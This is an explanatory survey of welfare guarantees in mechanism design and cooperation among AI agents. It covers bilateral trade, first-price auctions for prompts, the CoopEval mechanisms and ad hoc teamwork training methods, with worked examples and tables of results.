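The auction with the better ratio guarantees more money for the first set of bids and less for the second. A ratio therefore means little without its benchmark, and ratios with different benchmarks cannot be compared. Chen, Gravin and Lu say that a benchmark should make economic sense and be close to what an optimal auction could earn, but that there are "no formal criteria" for choosing between benchmarks.

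All these figures concern revenue. If copies cost nothing to make, giving them away maximizes welfare but raises no revenue, so the 2.42 result puts no limit on cooperation.

### One seller and one buyer

Welfare is hard to guarantee even in the simplest market, where one seller owns an item that one buyer may want, and each knows only their own value for it. Welfare here is the item's value to whoever ends up with it, since the payment only moves money between them.

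If the seller values the item at 40 and the buyer at 60, they should trade. Under VCG, the buyer pays 40, the value that the seller gives up, and the seller receives 60, the value that the buyer would lose without the seller, so somebody else has to provide the missing 20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can in general make honesty worthwhile, leave both traders willing to take part, run without a subsidy and ensure that every beneficial trade happens, all at once, as *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains.

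If honesty has to be a dominant strategy for both traders and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, the only option is to announce a price that both can accept or refuse. As Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) explain in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, the price can't depend on the seller's report, because the seller would exaggerate to raise it, or on the buyer's report, because the buyer would understate to lower it.

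A price set without knowing the traders' values can lose almost all of the possible welfare. Suppose the designer announces a price of 150, the seller values the item at 1 and the buyer values it at 100. The buyer refuses, the seller keeps the item, and welfare is 1 out of a possible 100. A price of 50 would have led to a trade here, but if the values were 0.4 and 40, the buyer would refuse that price and welfare would again be 1% of the maximum.

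*Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2020) proves that if values can be arbitrarily large or small, no honest, voluntary and subsidy-free mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare without information about the distributions. For example, a mechanism without random choices that guaranteed 10% would have to arrange a trade whenever the buyer's value was more than ten times the seller's.

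If a seller has a value of 1, every buyer with a value above 10 must get the item, and all of them must pay the same price, or some would lie to get a lower one. That price is at most 10, because a buyer with a value barely above 10 must be willing to pay it. By the same reasoning, if a buyer has a value of 1,000, every seller with a value below 100 must sell, and all of them must receive the same amount, which is at least 100. When the seller with a value of 1 meets the buyer with a value of 1,000, the buyer pays at most 10 and the seller receives at least 100, which is impossible without a subsidy. The researchers extend the proof to mechanisms that make random choices.

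### What one observation buys

This result changes if the designer knows one earlier seller's value. Dütting and colleagues show that announcing that value as the price gives expected welfare of at least half the best possible, whatever the distributions of the two traders' values, as long as the values are independent. The designer needs no information about buyers.

To see why, suppose the buyer's value is 100. For any two values drawn from the seller's distribution, each is equally likely to be the current seller's value, with the other becoming the price.

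- If the values are 10 and 40, a seller with 10 accepts a price of 40 and welfare is 100. A seller with 40 refuses a price of 10 and welfare is 40. The average is 70 out of 100.
- If the values are 10 and 200, the buyer refuses a price of 200 and welfare is 10. A seller with 200 rightly keeps the item and welfare is 200. The average is 105 out of a possible 150.
- If both values are above 100, no trade should happen and none does.

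In the first case, one of the two assignments achieves the optimal welfare, and in the second, the value above 100 alone is at least half of the optimal welfare. The average is therefore at least half of the optimal welfare for every pair.

No deterministic mechanism can improve on one half with a single observation. If the price sometimes exceeds twice the sampled value, it can rule out a trade that would have doubled welfare. If the price never does, suppose the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is equally likely to be 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on through a long list. The seller accepts the price only about half the time, and without a trade almost all the welfare is lost. Liu, Ren and Wang (2023), in *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades*, found that picking the price at random doesn't improve on one half either.

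More information raises the guarantee, as Cai and Wu (2023), in *On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, worked out in detail:

| What the designer knows | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | None |
| **One earlier seller's value** | 0.5 |
| **Three earlier sellers' values** | 0.578 |
| **The average value on one side** | 0.667 |
| **Both distributions, fixed price** | 0.72 |
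| **Both distributions, buyer makes an offer** | 0.746 |

No fixed price can guarantee more than 0.7381, even if the designer knows both distributions. Dobzinski and Shaulker exceeded this limit in June 2026 by letting the buyer make a single offer above a minimum price. Suppose the buyer's value is 100 and the seller's is equally likely to be 10 or 60. An offer of 60 always succeeds and earns the buyer 40. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and earns 45 on average, so the buyer offers 10 and expected welfare is 80. A minimum price of 60 raises expected welfare to 100. The seller still has a dominant strategy, but the buyer now has to know something about sellers' values.

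These guarantees look weaker under the stricter benchmark of gains from trade, the welfare that a trade adds. If the seller values the item at 90 and the buyer at 100, failing to trade still gives 90% of the best possible welfare but loses the entire gain of 10. Since the seller can always keep the item, gains from trade measure how much better off each side is than if it had withdrawn. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that announcing one sampled price, which guarantees half of the best possible welfare, guarantees no positive share of these gains when the two traders' value distributions differ.

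A mechanism can do better by using what the traders know about each other. Hartline describes one where a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The designer needs no information, and every equilibrium achieves at least a quarter of the best possible gains. Later work raised this guarantee to about 37%. These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers mechanisms where the traders report their values honestly. Here the proposer instead works out an offer from what it knows about the other trader. Deng and colleagues prove that when the proposers have only samples to go on, the better choice of proposer still secures at least 4% of the gains.

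### From rules to agents

An agent's worst-case score needs the same context that these theorems give. "Half of the best welfare, for any two independent distributions, given one earlier seller's value" specifies the benchmark, the partners and the available information. A matching impossibility result shows that an announced price with a guarantee of 0.5 is as good as possible. An agent's score of 0.5 is likewise the best possible if no agent could guarantee more with the same partners and information, but it is poor if another agent could guarantee 0.9.

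The theorems also show that people are much easier to predict when the rules are simple. The imitate-then-commit strategy can need millions of records to join a population with its own conventions, whereas setting a price takes one record. The two guarantees measure different things, but a seller facing a fixed price has only one sensible response, so the designer has to learn about sellers' values but not their conventions.

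An ordinary agent, however, can't choose the rules. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither friend has a dominant strategy, and neither can give the other one by playing differently. When the rules are very good, an agent can help achieve full welfare without any skill at cooperation. A program that bids its true value in a second-price auction with honest rivals does this. An evaluator would therefore learn little about an agent by including many such auctions in the class of games.

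An agent that can make binding promises falls between these cases. Suppose the first friend promises to pay the second 3 if the second goes to Bach and the first doesn't. Going to Bach then gives the second friend 1 if the first is there and 3 if not, while going to Stravinsky gives 0 or 2. Bach is better either way, so the second friend goes there. The first friend goes too and never has to pay, and welfare is 3, the maximum. But the promise works only if the first friend knows the second's payoffs and somebody can enforce it, and both conditions may fail when two cars meet on a motorway.

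## What rules achieve among AI agents: auctions, contracts, mediation and reputation

Guarantees for mechanisms assume that participants use dominant strategies or reach an equilibrium, but AI agents may do neither. Two studies from 2026 examine rules for such agents. One proves welfare guarantees for a simple auction and compares them with simulations. The other has language models play the same games under different rules.

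### Auctioning a user's prompt

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study a market where AI agents bid for each prompt a user submits. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing that answer. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. Welfare, which includes the platform's revenue, equals the winning agent's value.

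In this first-price auction, agents profit only if they bid less than their value. A second-price auction would remove the reason to do so, but bidders would have to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid truthfully.

Shading loses no welfare if all agents shade equally. Suppose two agents' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents. At equilibrium both bid half their value, so the agent with the higher value always wins. Welfare is lost when the agents shade by different amounts, as in an example from *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016). If the second agent's values range up to 20 cents instead, it faces a relatively weak rival and shades more. When its value is 15 cents, it bids about 5.7 and loses to the first agent if that agent has a value of 10 and bids 6.7. Welfare is then 10 out of a possible 15.

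Welfare at equilibrium is on average at least half the best possible. Any agent could bid half its value *v*. If this bid wins, the agent gains *v*/2. If it loses, the agent gains nothing, but the winning bid *p* is at least *v*/2. In both cases the agent's gain is at least *v*/2 − *p*. No agent can improve on its equilibrium bid, so the agents' total gain is on average at least half the highest value minus *p*. Adding the platform's revenue *p* to this total gives the bound on welfare.

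A random bid gives a better bound. Suppose the agent draws its bid *t* from between 0 and (1 − 1/*e*)*v* with probability density 1/(*v* − *t*). If the highest rival bid *p* is within this range, the agent's expected gain is

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v}(v-t)\,\frac{1}{v-t}\,dt=\left(1-\frac1e\right)v-p$$

The rest of the argument is unchanged and gives the usual guarantee of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, even if the agents' values are correlated. If the values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%. Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient* that this is the highest possible guarantee for independent values.

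Values for the same prompt are rarely independent, because a hard prompt lowers every agent's value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the higher guarantee still nearly holds if the values are nearly independent once all the agents have seen the prompt. In their data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only 5 percentage points more. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure the kind of independence the theorem assumes.

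### When several agents are good enough

Close competition also improves the guarantee. Suppose the highest value averages 10 cents, and at least two agents always value the prompt at 5 cents or more. The winning bid is then never below 5 cents at equilibrium, because these two agents can't both win and a loser would do better by bidding slightly more. This floor secures 5 cents of welfare, and the earlier argument secures 63% of the other 5, for a total of 8.2 cents, or 82%. If the floor is a fraction α of the expected top value, the guarantee is

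$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\frac{\alpha}{e}$$

Real markets will sometimes have only one good agent for an unusual prompt. Agents that know this can shade more, and the winning bid may fall below the floor. If at least *m* agents reach the floor with probability 1 − ε, the guarantee becomes

$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\alpha\max\left\{0,\;\frac1e-\big[\varepsilon^{m-1}\big(m-(m-1)\varepsilon\big)\big]^{1/m}\right\}$$

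With two agents and a floor of 50%, the guarantee falls from 82% to 75% if the floor fails on 1% of prompts, and back to 63% if it fails on more than about 7%. With a floor of 90% that fails on 10% of prompts, the guarantee rises from 63% for two competing agents to 74% for four and 84% for sixteen.

A platform can create a floor by entering its own model and publicly bidding that model's full value. This gives the same guarantee as a reliable floor, even if the model reaches α only on average.

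### How the auction does on real prompts

Trivedi and colleagues simulated the auction using 110 of the 112 language models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers to over 30,000 prompts. They set each model's value to its estimated chance of answering correctly minus a cost proportional to its size. They sorted the prompts into 20 groups and assumed that each bidder knew the prompt's group and its own value, but not its rivals' values. They computed a typical equilibrium and an adversarial one, in which each bidder lowers welfare as much as it can while staying within 5% of its best attainable profit.

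| Share of the best possible welfare | All prompts | Worst group of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **One model answers everything** | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| **Best model for each group** | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| **Auction, typical equilibrium** | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| **Auction, adversarial equilibrium** | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| **Guarantee from the floor theorem** | 79.9% | 67.6% |

The auction does better than assigning a model to each group because a specialist can outbid the group's usual leader on prompts where the leader is weak.

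The guarantee is about 19 percentage points below the typical result because it is calculated from the floor alone, with the worst case for everything else. It still helps identify risky markets. In random markets drawn from the same models, the bottom 0.1% of adversarial results was 82% of the best welfare where the guarantee was below 64%, and 96% where it was at least 90%.

Four small markets show the effect of competition more directly. When one strong general model faced three weaker specialised ones, the winner shaded its bid by 29.1% and the adversarial equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8%.

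These bidders were programs that computed an equilibrium, but language models that choose their own bids may not find it. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had language models bid in first-price auctions against copies of themselves. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed the equilibrium by 24% to 28% of the average equilibrium bid, usually by bidding too high. The reasoning model GPT-5-mini missed it by 0.08%, so equilibrium bidding may be a fair assumption for newer models in simple auctions.

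The guarantee also covers only a single auction. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of auctions in which an agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. If only one agent can do the next step, it bids as little as possible, the previous agent can't recover its costs, and the chain breaks down. In an auction for a single prompt, the same low bid would not reduce welfare, because the prompt would still go to the only agent able to answer it.

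### CoopEval: four ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 in five games. It told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of players, producing more than 50,000 decisions. Four games are social dilemmas, where self-interest leads to a worse result for everyone than cooperation: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other. The fifth is the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium.

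In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Tewolde and colleagues compare four mechanisms that leave the players free to act as before but can make cooperation an equilibrium:

- Repetition: after each round, the same players meet again with probability 80%. If both cooperate until somebody defects, a defector gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average.
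- Reputation: players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. They can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has defected against a partner in good standing.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator act for them. The mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a lone delegator, so a player who stays out gets at most 1 instead of 2.
- Contracting: players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If every cooperator collects 2 from the other player, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other does.

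For mediation and contracting, the models proposed the terms themselves and then voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all players strictly prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, although repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds. In the proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because no player can gain by refusing to carry it out. For reputation, the full result requires players to see the records of a partner's past partners too, because otherwise they can't tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one.

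This theorem guarantees less than the auction bounds, which hold at every equilibrium. It shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the price of anarchy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1/2 with or without them.

### What the models actually did

Tewolde and colleagues combined the four social dilemmas by rescaling payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The second column below applies the same scale to their results for each game. The third column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

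| Mechanism | Average | Lowest of the four games | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, including partners' partners** | 0.227 | 0.02 | – |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.321 | 0.04 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| **Contracting** | 0.801 | 0.71 | 0.999 |

The same theorem covers all four mechanisms, but their average scores range from 0.227 to 0.801, and their lowest scores differ even more. Reputation's worst-game score is no better than the score with no mechanism, although its average is more than three times as high.

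*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that these results may partly reflect how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new incentives openly, and one good proposal is often enough for everybody. Reputation requires an agent to interpret other players' histories and guess how they will interpret its own. Giving agents information about their partners' partners lowered the score, even though the theorem relies on that information. Under reputation, the models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

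Without a mechanism, selection pressure eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and welfare fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection pressure made cooperation nearly universal. The models did not learn during this process. The same strategies did better because the mix of partners had changed, so even a score for a set of rules depends on the population that uses them. The selection process also included only the six models, and a new agent designed to exploit the survivors might do well.

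The ranking of the mechanisms also varies. In the stag hunt, the average payoff was 3.67 with no mechanism. It rose least with contracting, to 4.33, and most with the simpler form of reputation, to 4.96. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 copies of one language model traded goods and could cheat each other, while the researchers gradually added programs that always cheated. Honest agents earned 1,556 on average with mediation and 1,209 with no mechanism, but only 1,130 with contracting and 1,105 with reputation. Contracts took several steps to arrange, and agents often rejected or ignored them, so trade fell by more than three quarters. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Tewolde cautions that other versions of the mechanisms tested in CoopEval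 might rank differently.

### An agent's score under different rules

The models' own ranking also changes with the rules. These are average payoffs for three of the six on the same scale:

| | None | Reputation, partner's record only | Mediation | Contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning** | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.853 | 1.138 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.090 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
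| **GPT-4o** | −0.132 | 0.344 | 0.243 | 0.450 |

Under this form of reputation, Qwen ranked first of the six and Gemini without reasoning ranked last. Under contracting, Gemini ranked first and Qwen fourth. A developer who tested only one mechanism could pick the wrong model for a platform that uses another.

Gemini's 1.138 also shows that these figures are not welfare scores, since a model can earn more than full cooperation would give it by collecting payments from others. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracting.

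For the candidate definition, reporting a separate score for each set of rules seems more useful than treating each combination of a game and a mechanism as a separate game and taking the minimum over all of them. Every model scored below 0.15 without a mechanism, so under that minimum all six would count as failures, and the large differences between them elsewhere would be hidden. Tewolde proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, with its requirements, guarantees, exact implementation, test results and known failures. An agent's score could then refer to the card for the rules that applied in the test.

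## Ad hoc teamwork: training and testing an agent for unknown teammates

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates met for the first time, without any prior agreement. For example, two cars that meet on a motorway usually have no contract, mediator or auction, so the result depends on how well each adapts to the other. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set ad hoc teamwork as a challenge for AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* in 2010. They compare it to strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training. Some of the strangers share no language.

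They propose the following test for deciding which of two agents is the better teammate:

1. Draw a task at random, and draw a team that can do it to a minimum standard from a pool of possible teammates.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Let each of the two agents fill the gap in turn, and record the team's score.
4. Repeat, and prefer the agent whose teams have the higher total.

Everyone in the pool must be competent, meaning that for every task, some team that includes them reaches the minimum standard. In Bach or Stravinsky, this excludes the friend who always stays at home, but not the friend who insists on Bach.

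Stone and colleagues write that a successful agent must perform well with any teammates, but their procedure adds up scores across teammates, so an agent that scores 10 with nine teammates and 0 with the tenth beats an agent that scores 8 with all ten. The candidate definition would rank the second agent higher.

According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of ad hoc teamwork research gives the whole team a single shared reward. Welfare is then that reward, and nobody can gain by exploiting a teammate. This restricts the research to a much narrower class of games, which excludes both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky.

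The problem can be hard even when rewards are shared, because the best action may be one that teaches the partner something. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which an agent can pull any of three levers, which it knows yield 6, 5 and 4 on average. Its partner can pull only the last two, and always picks the one with the highest average so far. The middle lever yields 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it yielded nothing when the partner tried it, the partner will stick with the last lever, which always yields 4. By pulling the middle lever once, the agent gives up 1 on average for an even chance of getting the partner to switch to it, which is worthwhile if enough rounds remain.

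### Why practising with copies fails

The simplest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with self-play using a small signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of the letters A to D. Bob gains 1 for a correct guess of the number, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if he declines to guess. He then learns the true number.

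A pair that trains together settles on a private code, such as A for 1 and B for 2. There are 24 such codes, all equally good. If Bob applies his own code to a stranger who uses a random one, he is right a quarter of the time and loses 8 points on average over the game. If he declines to guess until he has worked out the stranger's code, he can expect about 13 points out of 16. But self-play never rewards him for learning to do this, because his training partner always uses the code he already knows.

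### Keeping beliefs about the partner

An older approach gives the agent a list of ways a partner might behave, called types, and has it work out which one it is facing. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse this method in a model called a stochastic Bayesian game. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits a 2013 paper by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy with this model, the first comprehensive one to allow for both changing situations and unknown teammates.

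In the simplest version, the agent updates its belief in each type θ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta\mid H)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a^t\mid H^t)$$

Here *H* is the history so far, *a*ᵗ is what the partner did in round *t*, and π_θ is the probability that a partner of type θ would have done it. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under its current beliefs. Suppose a friend might always choose Bach, always choose Stravinsky or toss a coin, and all three are equally likely at first. After the friend chooses Bach two evenings in a row, the probabilities are 80%, 0% and 20%.

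The main guarantee concerns prediction. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if a player's beliefs give some probability to everything that can really happen, its predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate. Albrecht and colleagues show that this result carries over to their model.

Accurate predictions do not ensure good results, because they don't cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, an agent that has set off a grim trigger will soon predict its partner perfectly but can't restore cooperation.

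The real partner may also match none of the types on the list. Albrecht and colleagues identify conditions under which the agent will still complete its task, and provide a statistical test it can use during play to detect that a hypothesised type is wrong. In their experiments, the initial probabilities could significantly affect payoffs even in the long run.

Ni and colleagues use a related modern method. They sort training partners into groups whose members cooperate well with each other, train a separate response for each group, and have the agent infer which group a new partner resembles. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. When the agent could see the whole kitchen, it matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens. They offer no theoretical guarantee.

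### A game against nature

If the initial probabilities matter and nobody knows them, a cautious designer can prepare for the worst ones. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, treat training as a game between the agent and nature, which chooses how often each partner appears:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma)$$

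Here σ is a scenario (a particular set of partners), β(σ) is the probability that nature assigns to it, and *U* is the agent's expected payoff in it. Nature can minimize the agent's expected payoff by putting all the probability on the agent's worst scenario, so the agent that solves this problem also has the highest possible worst-case expected payoff.

The game has a value, which means that neither side would gain by learning the other's choice in advance. This follows from the classical minimax theorem, which applies when there are finitely many plans and scenarios and the expected payoff is linear in both the agent's probabilities and nature's. The payoff is linear here because an agent that acts randomly is equivalent to one that picks a complete deterministic plan at random before play begins.

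In one round of Bach or Stravinsky, an agent may meet a partner who always chooses Bach or one who always chooses Stravinsky. The hardest mix for the agent makes the two partners equally likely, and the agent's best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin. Training only against this mix would not be enough, because always choosing Bach does just as well against it but gets nothing with the partner who chooses Stravinsky. Training therefore has to adjust the agent and the mix together.

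The proof is sound for a single agent among fixed partners. But Villin and colleagues also include scenarios in which several copies of the agent play together, and there linearity fails. For example, two copies that must search different fields always fail if they follow the same deterministic plan, but succeed half the time if each picks a field by tossing a coin.

Their algorithm works as follows:

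1. Start with a random policy and make all scenarios equally likely.
2. Calculate or estimate the agent's payoff in each scenario.
3. Shift probability towards the scenarios where the agent does badly.
4. Improve the policy slightly against the mix of scenarios.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and return the policy from a randomly chosen repetition.

A second version shifts probability towards scenarios with high regret instead of low payoffs. This keeps partners with whom no agent could do well from dominating training, but the designer must first estimate the best response to every partner.

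### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The nine training partners included some that always cooperated, some that always defected, and tit-for-tat. The table gives the agent's total payoff over the three rounds.

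| Training method | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| **Minimax regret** | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| **All scenarios equally often** | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| **Self-play** | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |
| **No training (random moves)** | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

Each method came first on the measure it was designed for. Self-play did worse than random moves on all three.

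The maximin agent has the best worst-case score, but it achieves this by mostly defecting. Its worst partner is a permanent defector, and the only way to score 3 with that partner is to defect every time. Training therefore kept pairing the agent with defectors, so it hardly ever practised with anyone who cooperates.

Its regret of 9.00 is what each of two copies loses by defecting throughout, since each gets 3 instead of 12. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy might keep the same worst case with less regret. Such a policy could do better with some partners, but its largest regret could not fall below 9. To secure the full 3 from a permanent defector, an agent must defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does. Two copies of any such agent will therefore defect in every round. The algorithm of Powers and colleagues avoids this outcome by using some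 early rounds to recognise copies, but in a three-round game an agent cannot do that without giving up part of the guarantee.

The preference for defection also depends on the fact that these scores count only the agent's own payoff. If welfare is the sum of both payoffs, cooperating in any round adds 3 to it, whatever the partner does in that round. Over three rounds, an agent that always cooperates guarantees total welfare of at least 15, while one that always defects guarantees only 6. With this sum as its welfare function, the candidate definition would therefore favour the agent that always cooperates, even though a partner that always defects would exploit that agent.

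### Cooking with strangers

The second test used a cooking game in which two players earn 20 points each for every tomato soup they deliver, so their interests coincide. Villin and colleagues trained one population of ten partners for practice and another for the final test, giving the partners different attitudes to risk and to each other's rewards. These are the results in points, averaged over two kitchens:

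| Training method | Worst case, practice partners | Worst case, new partners | Average, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | 225.3 | 66.0 | 195.7 | 266.4 |
| **Minimax regret** | 144.3 | 65.1 | 172.2 | 248.2 |
| **All scenarios equally often** | 96.8 | 33.6 | 151.4 | 327.1 |
| **Own earlier versions** | 0.2 | 16.7 | 152.2 | 369.7 |
| **Self-play** | 15.7 | 6.7 | 117.4 | 367.5 |

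With new partners, maximin training had about twice the worst-case score of uniform training and ten times that of self-play. It also had the highest average score, so in this game there was no trade-off between the worst case and the average. Villin and colleagues think the changing mix of partners may have acted as a curriculum that sped up learning. The 0.9-point difference between the worst-case scores of the two minimax methods is far too small to matter, because each method had only three training runs.

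The minimax argument applies only to the practice partners. The maximin agent's worst-case score fell from 225.3 with those partners to 66.0 with new ones. Both populations came from the same training procedure, so partners from another developer could differ much more from the practice partners.

### A guarantee for nearby partners

To extend the guarantee, Villin and colleagues assume that every new scenario resembles one in the training set. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in the situation where these differ most. If every new scenario is within ε of a training scenario, the agent's worst case falls by less than

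$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T^2\,\lVert\rho\rVert}{2}$$

where *T* is the number of rounds and ‖ρ‖ is the largest payoff in a round. The loss grows with the square of *T* because each unexpected action can affect every later round as well as the current one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, the new partners were within ε = 0.5 of the training partners, so their chances of cooperating differed by at most 25 percentage points. With three rounds and a top payoff of 5, the formula allows a loss of 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25. Subtracting this from the original guaranteed worst case of 3.00 gives −8.25. No payoff in this game is negative, so any agent would meet that guarantee.

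A more careful calculation doesn't help, because the bound on the loss is still more than 3. In each round, a nearby partner acts differently with probability at most 1/4. When it does, the agent can lose at most what it could still earn, which is 15, 10 or 5 points depending on the round. The total loss is therefore at most 30/4 = 7.5. In the experiment, the maximin agent's worst case with new partners stayed at 3.00, but only because defecting earns at least 1 per round with any partner.

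In longer games, partners must be almost identical for the guarantee to be useful. Ni and colleagues' version of Overcooked lasts 400 steps and gives a reward of 20 per soup, so keeping the allowed loss to one soup would require an ε of about 0.00001. The guarantee may be useful for short encounters with partners whose behaviour the designer knows very precisely, but designers know few strangers that well.

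### ROTATE and the competent teammate

A fixed set of practice partners will always leave gaps. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, let the training program invent new partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. They measure a weakness by cooperative regret:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\rho)=V(\mathrm{BR}(\rho),\rho)-V(\pi,\rho)$$

Here *V* is the team's expected total reward, π is the agent, ρ is the partner, and BR(ρ) is the best response to that partner. Like adaptive regret, this measure accounts for the partner's reactions.

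An agent with zero regret would cooperate perfectly with every partner, but such an agent may not exist. Wang and colleagues give the example of two agents who each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. As with the two stubborn friends in Bach or Stravinsky, the agent can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1/2 with either partner. Even the best possible agent can therefore have positive regret.

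Regret alone is also a poor guide to which partners are worth practising with. In a small game from Wang and colleagues, a partner who chooses X gives the team 5 whatever the agent does. A partner who chooses Y gives the team 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if the agent chooses B. The agent's regret is always zero with the first partner, so a program that selects partners for high regret will pick the second, although no agent can get more than 1 with that partner.

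Wang and colleagues therefore restrict attention to competent partners, with whom a best response achieves at least some level *K*. This is close to the 2010 definition, except that the other team members may be any agents and not just those in a given pool. To generate such partners, the program maximises regret plus λ times the reward that the partner achieves with its best response. Let *S* be that reward, and let *X* be the reward that the partner achieves with our agent. Regret is never negative, so the most competent possible partner, with reward *R*_max, would score at least λ*R*_max. The partner that the program chooses must score at least as much:

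$$(S-X)+\lambda S\;\ge\;\lambda R_{\max}$$

Since *X* is at least *R*_min, the lowest reward that any partner could achieve with our agent, it follows that

$$S\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}$$

In the game with X and Y, suppose the agent always chooses B, so *R*_max is 5 and *R*_min is 0. With λ = 1, the partner's competence must be at least 2.5, which rules out Y.

### Sabotage

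A partner can meet this condition and still be useless to practise with. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef working in a narrow corridor. It cooks well but stops for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. The robot counts as competent because its best partner keeps away, but an agent that comes too close once can't do anything useful afterwards.

They say that a training objective encourages sabotage if a partner can raise its score by becoming incompetent in situations the agent reaches. They define sabotage by the objective because the same behaviour can have an innocent cause, such as the robot's concern for safety. To discourage sabotage, they measure regret and competence from all the situations that arise in training, including those the partner reaches only with our agent. A second theorem gives a similar lower bound on competence, but it is averaged over these situations,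 so a partner could still be incompetent in a few rare ones.

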